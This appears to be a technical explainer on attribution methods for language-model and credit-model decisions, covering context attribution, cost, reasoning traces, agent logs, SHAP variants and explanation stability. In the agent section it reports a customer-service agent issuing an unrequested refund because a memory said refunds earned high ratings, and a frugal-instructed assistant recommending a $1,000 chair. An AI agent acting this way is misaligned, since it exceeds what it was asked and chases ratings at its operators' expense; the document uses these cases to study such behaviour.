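Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens are the smallest features a method can score, but scoring each one in a 100,000-token file would produce 100,000 scores. Deleting a fragment, such as "ruptcy" from "bankruptcy", would also mainly test how the model handles misspelt text. Most methods therefore score words, phrases, sentences, paragraphs or whole documents.

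What an attribution shows depends on the size of the unit being scored. Scores for documents show whether the refusal came from the payslips or the credit report, but that is little use to an applicant who wants to know what was in the report. Scores for sentences can point to a missed payment. Scores for single words can be misleadingly small, because the rest of a sentence often implies the missing word. Removing "default" from "She missed four payments and went into default" still leaves the four missed payments in the input.

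*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that uses a grammatical parser to divide sentences into phrases that make sense to a reader. Users can also exempt some text from scoring, such as punctuation and standing instructions. Exempt text stays in every altered prompt, which can hide part of the explanation. For example, if the lender exempts instructions that include "refuse anyone with a default", the scores will attribute a refusal to the applicant's default and omit the rule.

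### What to measure

When a model's probabilities are available, the usual choice is the log-probability of the answer it originally gave. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a response $R$ made of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, written from a context $C$ and a question $Q$,

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_i \log p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

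The method deletes part of the context and calculates how likely the model would then be to write its original response. The model doesn't have to write anything new, so each call takes relatively little compute.

The same formula can explain a single statement by adding up only the terms for that statement's tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for sentences and phrases selected from a longer response. Suppose the model writes "Her debts exceed her income. The loan is refused." The calculation for the second sentence leaves the first in place, which makes a refusal likely even if the debt figures are missing from the file. The figures therefore get low scores, even though the refusal depended on them.

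When a commercial service returns only text, the method must have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. A common measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a second model produces to represent a text's meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a passage about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. When they delete "and raised" from the passage, the new answer is that she was born in Houston, and its similarity score is 0.4, compared with 1 for an identical answer. The method therefore treats "and raised" as important because deleting it changes the wording of the answer, even though the birthplace stays the same. The method can also miss a change in meaning, since "approved" and "not approved" can have similar embeddings.

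In tests, some text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities. People who compared the explanations noticed differences in faithfulness between methods that the automated tests had rated as similar, though such impressions are a weak test of faithfulness.

The score can also measure something other than support for the answer. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and may call a banana yellow whatever colour it is in the picture. They measure how close the model's answer is to the one it gives from the text alone, so a positive score for a word means that the word moves the answer closer to the text-only one. They combine the scores into one measure of bias towards answering without the image. On a benchmark designed to provoke this bias, accuracy was 96%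 in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias and 15% in the tenth with the highest.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

Deletion-based scores identify the text that caused a model to make a statement, which may not be text that supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this distinction because a model can misinterpret its sources. If it interprets "no defaults since 2019" as a recent default, a search for supporting text would find nothing, but deletion would identify that phrase, and a person checking the decision could spot the mistake.

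Text can also support an answer without causing it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of programming documentation that a model has already learned in training. Deleting the relevant passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score, just as an irrelevant one would. They compared how each of four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after models were fine-tuned on some of the material. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

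Trinh and colleagues count the low score as a failure because the passage still supports the answer. But the score is correct as a measure of whether the model needed the passage, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues intended their method to give low scores when a model answers from memory. Such scores are useful for trimming a long prompt, but they could lead someone collecting evidence for an auditor to discard the best passage in the file.

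### What one explanation costs

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that using LIME to find unnecessary examples in a prompt costs over $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The estimate assumes 1,000 altered prompts per explanation and 50 test cases, for a total of 50,000 calls. The paper gives GPT-4o's price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the input alone would cost $100 with prompts averaging only about 800 tokens.

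A long file costs far more. At the same input price, explaining one decision with 1,000 calls and a 100,000-token prompt uses 100 million tokens and costs $250. If the altered copies leave out half the text on average, the cost falls to $125. Token counts are a better guide than dollar amounts, because GPT-4o is no longer OpenAI's leading model and prices change often.

These figures also leave out caching, in which a provider stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Caching suits leave-one-out, the simplest attribution method, which deletes one unit at a time. Everything before the deleted unit is unchanged, so on average the model reprocesses only about half the prompt. LIME benefits less because it deletes many units at random, usually including one near the beginning, and the model must reprocess everything after the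 first deletion. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out with caching, coarse-to-fine search and smaller substitute models.

### Searching from coarse to fine

MExGen reduces the number of calls by scoring large units first and dividing only the most important ones. For a report with ten paragraphs, each containing ten sentences of 20 words, leave-one-out would need 2,000 calls to score every word. Scoring the ten paragraphs, then the ten sentences of the top paragraph, then the 20 words of its top sentence would need only 40.

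The search does not examine the parts of a paragraph that scores low, but a paragraph can score low even when the model uses its content. If two paragraphs both mention the default, deleting either one leaves the model with the other, so both may score close to zero and the search may skip them. LIME and SHAP can detect some of this duplication because they also delete several units together.

MExGen includes a version of LIME that makes only five or ten altered copies of the prompt per unit of text, where LIME usually makes thousands regardless of the number of units. Each copy drops only a few units, so the explanation reflects the effects of small changes to the prompt more accurately than the effects of removing much of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that deleting the text MExGen ranked highest changed the output more than deleting the text other methods chose. MExGen also did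 better than explanations that language models gave of their own answers, including those of DeepSeek-V3, a model much too large for most researchers to run themselves.

### Assuming that few sentences matter

ContextCite needs fewer calls because it assumes that most of the context is irrelevant to any one statement. It works much like LIME:

1. Split the context into sentences, and for each altered copy keep or drop every sentence with equal probability.
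2. Calculate the probability of the original response for each copy, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear surrogate with the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the scores.

The surrogate predicts log-odds because a linear model can output any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The lasso matters because there are usually fewer copies than sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 copies to score 98 sentences about Antarctica. Ordinary regression has no unique solution with 32 measurements and 98 unknowns, but the lasso can still find a good one if only a few of the unknowns are far from zero. Here, two sentences accounted for nearly all the change in the response, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

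The assumption held in tests on news summaries and on questions about encyclopedia articles, where only a handful of sentences usually changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. This is good evidence for tasks where a statement repeats a fact from the text. But a credit decision may draw on dozens of entries in a file, each with a small effect, and then 32 copies would be too few.

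*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) criticises ContextCite for requiring too much computation, being sensitive to redundant text and working only on sentences. The point about redundancy is fair, since the lasso may give all the credit to one of two sentences with the same meaning. The limit to sentences is less serious than the paper suggests, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words. HETA scores tokens using the model's internal calculations. The paper's benchmark mixes a story with a science passage and checks which one gets the credit for a science answer. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on it, and ContextCite scored slightly below zero. However, by the paper's definition HETA's score could not exceed 1, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

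### Explaining a cheaper model

Liu and colleagues run LIME or Kernel SHAP on a small, cheap model and use the result to explain an expensive one. This can work because language models often respond similarly to the same text, but it can also fail, so they check the cheap model in two ways. For each task, they compare explanations from both models on a sample of cases. They accept the cheap model only if a statistical test shows that its explanations are, on average, at least 90% as faithful to the expensive model as those computed on the expensive model itself. Then, for each new input, they check that the two models give the same answer.

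Their main result is over 90% fidelity for 9.5% of the cost, but the saving depends on the task. For LIME explanations of GPT-4o, the best of the paid substitutes cut the cost to about 10% on film-review sentiment, 21% on exam questions and 8% on short factual answers. The screening rarely accepted an inadequate substitute, although with LIME it also rejected about a fifth to a quarter of the acceptable ones.

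The screening itself can require up to 50,000 calls to the expensive model (50 cases with 1,000 altered prompts each), as many as the job that was too expensive in the first place. It often stops much sooner, and a company with thousands of cases spreads the cost over all of them, but a company with only 50 might save nothing.

The greater risk is that the two models reach the same answer for different reasons. The check on each input compares only the answers, and the test on the task guarantees only an average. *AttriBoT* found that smaller substitutes gave attributions less faithful to the larger model's. Liu and colleagues used their explanations to shorten prompts and find corrupted examples. A developer can check whether a shortened prompt still works, but an applicant who receives an explanation of a different model has no similar way to test it.

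### Why single-word scores miss "never fails"

All the methods so far give each unit one score and add the scores up. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) show what this misses in *SPEX*, using the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores how positive the sentence is, and we hide "never", "fails" or both. The numbers here are invented.

| Words visible | Neither | "never" only | "fails" only | Both |
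|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +1 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

Adding "never" first lowers the score by 4, but adding it after "fails" raises the score by 6. The Shapley value of "never" is the average of these changes, +1. "Fails" also gets +1, so both words look mildly positive. Removing "never" lowers the score from +3 to −3, whereas a reader would expect it to fall only to +2.

Leave-one-out gives each word +6, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting either one alone. Adding the two scores gives a predicted drop of 12 for deleting both, but the real drop is 2. No pair of single-word scores can add up to match all three deletions, because the effect of each word depends on the other.

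SPEX adds scores for groups of words. Let $s$ be $-1$ for a visible word and $+1$ for a hidden one. The table then follows exactly from

$$v=-0.5-0.5\,s_{\text{never}}-0.5\,s_{\text{fails}}+2.5\,s_{\text{never}}\,s_{\text{fails}}.$$

The coefficient for the pair is five times as large as the one for either word. An expression of this kind, which mathematicians call a Fourier transform, exists for any model and any number of words. The large coefficients are hard to find because 1,000 words contain about eight trillion groups of five.

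SPEX relies on only a few coefficients being large, and on most of those belonging to small groups of words. It chooses which words to hide so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. It then repeats the measurements with systematic changes to the hidden words. Each change either flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in that coefficient's group, so the pattern of flips reveals the group's members. Engineers use the same mathematics to locate errors in radio messages.

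The number of calls SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that it already needs about 20,000 calls for 100 features. On the same scaling, 1,000 features would take about 30,000.

ProxySPEX gets equally good results with about a tenth of the calls. It hides words at random, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Trees find a combination such as "never fails" most easily when at least one of the words also matters by itself. To check whether this is typical, Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images and left out one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the largest interactions. However, the models in that check were small, and ProxySPEX could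 miss a combination whose parts have no effect separately.

The table shows what these calls would cost for the lender's 100,000-token file, divided into about 100 sections, at 25 cents a call, if every call uses the full length of the file.

| Method | Model calls | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | $8 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | $25 |
| LIME with 1,000 copies | 1,000 | $250 |
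| ProxySPEX | about 2,000 | about $500 |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | about $5,000 |

The extra calls improve the fit. When Butler and colleagues hid random parts of the input, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 20% better than single-feature scores did. They also report that SHAP scores can predict worse than guessing the average output every time. This test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because SHAP gives most weight to coalitions that keep nearly all or almost none of the input, whereas a random mask hides about half.

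A better fit also makes the explanation longer. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to keep its accuracy, many of them for groups of words, while most of Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME explanations used ten features.

### Estimating every deletion at once

Leave-one-out still needs one call per unit, so scoring every token in a long file takes many calls. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose number of calls does not depend on prompt length. Instead of deleting units, the method gives each one a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and controls how much the model can attend to that unit.

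Backpropagation, the standard technique for training neural networks, calculates in one pass how the output responds to a slight turn of each dial, but that response can poorly predict the effect of complete removal. If the log-probability falls by $w+2w^2$ when a dial is at $w$, the slope at zero predicts a drop of 1 for complete removal ($w=1$), but the true drop is 3. The method estimates the missing curvature by turning all the dials together in random directions and averaging the results.

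This approach works only if the model is "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of calls then depends only on the error the user will accept. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many calls. They also prove that no method using the same kind of information can do fundamentally better.

Nobody yet knows whether large models are stable enough. The paper tests one prompt with 12 passages on a Llama model with a billion parameters, and describes its experiments as "extremely minimal". Only the seventh passage contains the answer to the prompt's question. The paper directly measures the effect of deleting that passage and uses the new method for the other 11, so it tests the method only on passages irrelevant to the answer. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it cannot be used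 with services that return only text.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also use internal calculations to keep the computation per explanation constant. Like FastSHAP, their method trains a separate explainer in advance. Each new explanation then takes two runs of the model and one of the explainer, which makes the method 187 times faster than Kernel SHAP.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the lender's model writes "Debts of $30,000 are 75% of income, above the 50% limit" and then "Refused". If we delete the debt figure from the file but keep the reasoning, the model will almost certainly still write "Refused", because the reasoning repeats the figure. The debt figure therefore gets an attribution score close to zero, even though it led to the refusal.

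The alternative is to delete the figure and let the model reason again from the beginning. This comes closer to what the applicant wants to know, but it is expensive. If the reasoning takes 5,000 tokens, 1,000 altered files require five million new tokens, or $50 at GPT-4o's output price, plus the cost of the input. A model can also reason differently each time it reads the same file, so some changes in its answers will be due to chance.

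*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which keeps the reasoning fixed but scores every step of it. The method deletes each sentence of the prompt and each step of the reasoning in turn, and records how the log-probability of every later step changes. A user can then trace the debt figure's influence to the step that mentions it, and from there to the refusal. A prompt of ten sentences followed by 90 steps, including the answer, takes only 100 calls but produces 4,905 scores.

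Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Deleting the reasoning steps it ranked highest usually reduced the probability of later text more than deleting steps chosen by other methods. The models relied heavily on the prompt at first, then less as they built on their own reasoning, and then more again, usually between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models were checking their answers against the question, but they have not confirmed this.

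Such checks may have no effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each possible answer after every reasoning step. A single step often fixed the model's answer well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% and hardly affected performance. A late step can therefore score highly in AttriCoT because it influences the next few sentences, even if it has no bearing on the decision. An explanation for the applicant should use the scores that measure influence on the answer.

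### Models that act

Some language models work as agents, which use tools, look up records and take actions. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that refunds a customer who only asked about a late delivery, though nothing in the log looks like an error. The paper's method replays the log one entry at a time and calculates how likely the refund is after each entry. The probability jumps when the agent retrieves a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The method then looks for the sentences responsible by deleting sentences from that entry and by testing each one alone.

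Replaying the log takes only one call per entry, but it credits each entry with the change it makes in a single order of arrival. Shapley values are averaged over all orders to avoid depending on one. A log has a natural order, so choosing one is less arbitrary than it would be for income and debt, but the order still affects the result. If the memory and a later message from the customer would each have been enough to trigger the refund, the memory gets all the credit because it came first. An agent's own note that it will now issue a refund could also be given credit that belongs to whatever prompted the note.

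Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight logs they constructed themselves, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, an assistant instructed to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair, and the method traces this to the customer's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The examples are convincing, but eight are too few to show how often the method is wrong. According to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which proposes a common benchmark, there is still no consistent way to compare such methods across different kinds of agent.

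Ranking log entries by their effect on an action can also be too vague. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) has the auditor ask a question in ordinary language and scores the entries with respect to it. For example, the memory of good ratings may explain why the agent gave a refund at all, while the amount may have come from an invoice it read several steps later.

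## How removed features, random samples and correlated inputs change the answer

Two people can explain the same decision by the same model and get different scores. The scores depend on how the method fills in missing features, and many methods also draw background rows or altered copies of the input at random. Retraining the model can also make features that carry similar information swap places in the ranking. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or slightly changes the input or the model.

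### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

The three SHAP variants compared earlier for their computing cost differ only in the value function $v(S)$:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\big].$$

Here $x_S$ is the applicant's values for the features in the coalition $S$, $\bar S$ is the set of missing features, $b$ is a single baseline, $z$ is a randomly chosen past applicant, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is an average over past applicants. In conditional SHAP, that average includes only past applicants who match the current applicant on every feature in $S$.

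An example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how much this matters. Suppose two credit bureaus each report whether an applicant has ever defaulted. Half of past applicants have defaulted, and the two reports always agree. The lender's model uses only the first bureau's report, and outputs 1 (refuse) if it shows a default and 0 otherwise. The table explains the model's output of 1 for an applicant with a default on both reports.

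| Value function | Output with neither report | First only | Second only | Both | Score for first report | Score for second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (someone with no defaults) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The interventional and conditional rows differ only in the coalition that keeps just the second report. Interventional SHAP fills in the first report from a random past applicant, and half of past applicants have defaulted. Conditional SHAP uses only past applicants with a default at the second bureau, all of whom also have one at the first. Knowing the second report therefore determines the model's output, so that report gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

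The effect grows with the correlation. If the bureaus agree with probability $p$, conditional SHAP assigns the second report a value of $p/2-\tfrac14$. This value is 0.2 when they agree 90% of the time and zero when they agree half the time, at which point the reports are independent. Interventional and conditional SHAP coincide when the features are independent.

The baseline row depends on the person chosen for comparison. If that person had also defaulted, both scores would be zero, because replacing that person's values with the applicant's would change nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the other two variants partly to avoid this choice.

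### True to the model or true to the data

An applicant who persuades the second bureau to correct its record will still be refused, which is the main argument for interventional SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, found that interventional scores were the better guide to changing a model's prediction. They also help with debugging. If a medical model receives both weight and body mass index, interventional scores can show which one it uses, whereas conditional scores spread the credit over both.

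The same paper recommends conditional scores for scientific discovery. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity wants to know which genes are involved in a disease, and may not care which of several correlated genes the model used. When the model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, conditional scores recovered more of the truly relevant features. But interventional scores improved with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. A scientist can therefore get much of the benefit of conditional scores by changing the model and still using interventional scores.

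The case against interventional scores is strongest when a model discriminates through a proxy. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that these scores can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. If a lender's model ignores ethnicity but relies on a postcode that closely tracks it, interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a score of zero. The score is correct in that the model's formula doesn't use ethnicity, but an auditor might wrongly take it as evidence that the model treats ethnic groups alike. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a dispute over indirect influence, and notes that some researchers want the score to include influence through proxies.

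Conditional SHAP would give ethnicity some credit here. It would also give ethnicity credit if the model used only income and income differed between ethnic groups, so the score alone can't show whether the lender is using an unacceptable proxy.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. If the data records income to the nearest dollar, there may be no past applicants with exactly the same income and debt to average over. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that direct averaging fails when there are many features, and relies on methods that train another model to estimate the missing averages. The explanation then depends on a second black box, whose errors the applicant can't see.

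For a refused applicant, the worse failure is changing a feature that the explanation highlighted and getting the same decision, so interventional scores are the better choice. An auditor looking for proxies has good reason to compute both interventional and conditional scores. A chart labelled only "SHAP values" doesn't show which kind it plots.

### Inputs that cannot exist

Interventional SHAP ignores how features depend on each other, so it can run the model on descriptions of people who could not exist. In census data, it may combine "never married" with "husband". Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, mention people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. LIME can create such inputs too. The training data contains nothing like them, so the model's outputs for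 them may be meaningless, but those outputs still affect the scores.

They can even produce nonzero scores for a model that treats every real person identically. Mase and colleagues suggest a data set with one feature for whether a person has children and another for whether the first child is a boy. Suppose a third of people have no children, a third have a first-born girl and a third have a first-born boy. The model outputs 0 for all of them and would output 1 only for an impossible person, one with no children and a first-born boy. For someone without children, interventional SHAP gives "no children" a score of +⅙ and "no first-born boy" a score of −⅙, because when it keeps "no children" and fills in the other feature from the data, it creates the impossible person a third of the time. Conditional SHAP gives both features zero.

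A defender of interventional SHAP can reply that the model really would output 1 for that input and that an engineer might want to know this, but that output is irrelevant to anyone who will ever receive a decision.

Mase and colleagues propose cohort Shapley, a method that uses only real cases. Its value function averages the model's outputs for the people in the data who are similar to the applicant on the features in $S$. It needs only a list of past predictions, so they could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It gave race a score for each defendant even though, by their account, the tool was trained without race as an input. The user must decide how similar is similar enough, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) acknowledges that the scores depend on this decision. Cohort Shapley avoids unrealistic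 combinations of features, but it gives credit to features the model doesn't use, so it doesn't settle the dispute about what a score should mean.

### Running the same explanation twice

LIME's scores depend on which altered copies it draws. A linear surrogate for the original loan model has to fit four numbers, a starting value and three coefficients. With four copies, it will usually fit them all exactly, so the weights make no difference. Here are three samples of four copies, using the coalition scores from the first section.

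| Coalitions drawn | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Years employed (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C together; A, B; A, C; B, C | +6 | −24 | 0 |
| A, B, C together; A alone; B alone; C alone | +9 | −15 | −3 |
| A, B, C together; A, C; A alone; none | +12 | −24 | +6 |

Years employed counts for the applicant in one run, against her in another and not at all in the third. Real runs of LIME use far more copies and vary less, but they also draw from far more possible copies. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) also describes LIME as sensitive to sampling noise.

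The kernel width is a separate problem because no value is correct in general. In the loan example, changing it altered the coefficients even though every fit used all eight coalitions. A narrow kernel keeps the surrogate close to the applicant but gives most of the sample almost no weight. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, a copy missing 15 of 30 features counts for 1/32,768 as much as the original. A wide kernel uses more of the sample, but the surrogate then describes people less like the applicant.

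BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one that returns a range for each coefficient. If the range for years employed runs from −3 to +6, the user can see that its sign is uncertain and draw more copies. A range is more informative than a single number, but it reflects the sampling and not the choice of kernel width, so a coefficient with a narrow range can still change under another reasonable width. Visani and colleagues propose indices that measure whether repeated runs of LIME select the same features and give them similar coefficients.

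SHAP's scores can change between runs as well, because users often draw a new sample of background rows. In a linear model, for example, the score for income depends on how far the applicant's income is from the average of those rows. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and each $1,000 of income adds one point to the model's output. The average income of 100 randomly drawn applicants will typically be off by about $2,000, so the score for income will be off by about two points. A feature that scores only one point lower can easily rank above income in another run.

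Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens. They kept the trained model and the input fixed, drew five sets of 100 background rows, and compared the resulting explanations in pairs. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 loan records with ten features, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons for an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Each explanation could use up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every combination of the ten features, so the differences probably came from the background rows.

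Results on the German Credit data were much steadier. With the same kind of network, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of explanations. Hwang and colleagues open with a real but extreme example from this data set, an applicant whose two explanations have no top-three feature in common. One lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other lists savings, checking account and credit history.

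The scores usually changed little, but several were close enough together that their order changed. An engineer reading a chart might rightly ignore such a change, but a lender that tells applicants only the main reason for a refusal would give some of them a different reason. On the loan records, explanations for several of the models varied more when the prediction was confident than when it was borderline.

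Repairs exist, but each has a drawback:

- A better background sample helps a little. A method called "compress then explain", which selects rows that represent the whole data set, lowered the 42.9% to 32.0%.
- Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages made repeated runs agree much more closely, but on the wrong answer, if the aim is to compare applicants with the real data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.
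- More rows and more runs both take more computing time. Explaining 9,000 applicants once, with 100 rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to get the same explanation every time, but the chosen rows are still just as arbitrary.

Sengupta and colleagues propose summarising stability in one number, the Explanation Reliability Index:

$$\text{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},$$

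where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and those produced after small changes. The changes can be noise in the input, a redundant copy of a feature, a model update or a shift in the data. An explanation that never changes has an index of 1.

The index can mislead if people read it as a general grade. A method that attributed every refusal to debt, regardless of the model, would get a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues say the index is meant to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. The index also depends on the distance measure. An average change of four points on the lender's 100-point scale gives an index of 0.2, but dividing all the scores by 100 raises it to 0.96 unless the distance measure corrects for scale.

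### When retraining changes the ranking

A lender that retrains its model may find that the new version makes nearly the same decisions but ranks the features differently. In Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a mathematical theorem shows why no method can always prevent this. It concerns collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated, and rankings of overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. Caraker and colleagues define three properties:

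- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. That order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

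The argument assumes only that training can produce two models with opposite orders. The paper calls this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The theorem follows easily from this assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds.

It holds most clearly when two features are interchangeable, meaning that neither the data nor the training method favours one of them. Each will then rank higher in half of all training runs, so two independent runs rank them in opposite orders with probability $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. In gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, small random differences decide which feature the first tree uses. Later trees fit only what remains unexplained, so the other feature has much less left to contribute. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting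 Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, studies this mechanism.

Correlation alone does not make feature rankings unstable. In a breast cancer data set, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and swapped in only 2%. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features but no unstable rankings. They present this as a check that their diagnostic does not raise false alarms.

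Their survey of 77 public data sets found instability in 68%, meaning that at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. This does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. The share of unstable data sets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more, which have more pairs that could qualify.

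In a simulation, Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the applicants refused, the main reason given for the refusal depended on which model produced the explanation. The researchers built the data to contain this problem, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens at banks.

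The formulas that predict the size of the effect are less reliable than the theorem. For a correlation of 0.9, the simplest version predicts that a boosted model will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as its partner, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Some of the reported instability came from the test design, because each model was evaluated on different data. When every model was evaluated on the same data, the share of unstable pairs in the breast cancer data fell from 37% to 23%.

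These tests all come from Caraker and colleagues, but other work supports the general pattern. Dong and Rudin showed in 2020 that importance rankings can vary widely among models that perform almost equally well. Hwang and colleagues also compared retraining with rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on small data sets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on large ones.

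One objection is that a refused applicant doesn't need an explanation that stays the same when the model is retrained, as the theorem requires. She wants to know about the model used to refuse her, and a different explanation for next year's model may be correct for that model. Caraker and colleagues accept that a single deployed model can have a reproducible ranking. Stability across retraining matters more to a scientist who wants to draw conclusions about a disease, or to an auditor who wants a finding to hold after the next update.

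There are several ways around the theorem, and each gives up one of the three properties. A lender can explain only the deployed model and accept that the ranking may change, or it can allow ties, as Caraker and colleagues recommend. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages their SHAP scores and reports features as tied when a statistical test can't separate them. A refusal letter would then name income and the debt ratio jointly.

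The ties do more of the work here than the averaging. If two features are truly interchangeable, averaging over more models brings their scores closer together, but which one is slightly ahead is still a matter of chance. Averaging can settle the order only when there is a real difference to find, and a small difference can take many models. To keep the error rate at 5%, the number required is about

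$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance and $\sigma$ is how much the measured difference varies between models. For the two measures of cell size, that comes to about 120 models.

With 25 models, the study found that features swapped places less than 1% of the time in one synthetic test, between 3% and 4% of the time in another, and 29.8% of the time for the two measures of cell size. With 50 models, the cell-size rate fell to zero, but the study had trained only 50 models for this data set, so every group of 50 probably contained the same models.

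DASH can also mislead applicants. Suppose half of the retrained models use only the first bureau's report and half use only the second. The average would rate the two reports as equally important, but correcting the second report would not help an applicant refused by a model that uses only the first.

The theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the features have equal effects and play the same role in the data. It is unclear how different the features must be before their ranking becomes stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a modest difference in effect, the features swap ranks in 48% of cases in one of the paper's tables and in none in another. The experiments also used the interventional setting of the standard SHAP software, so they don't directly test conditional SHAP.

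### When methods disagree

Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction by the same model, which Krishna, Han and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Typical pairs of explanations therefore agreed somewhat, but not enough for a reader to substitute one for the other.

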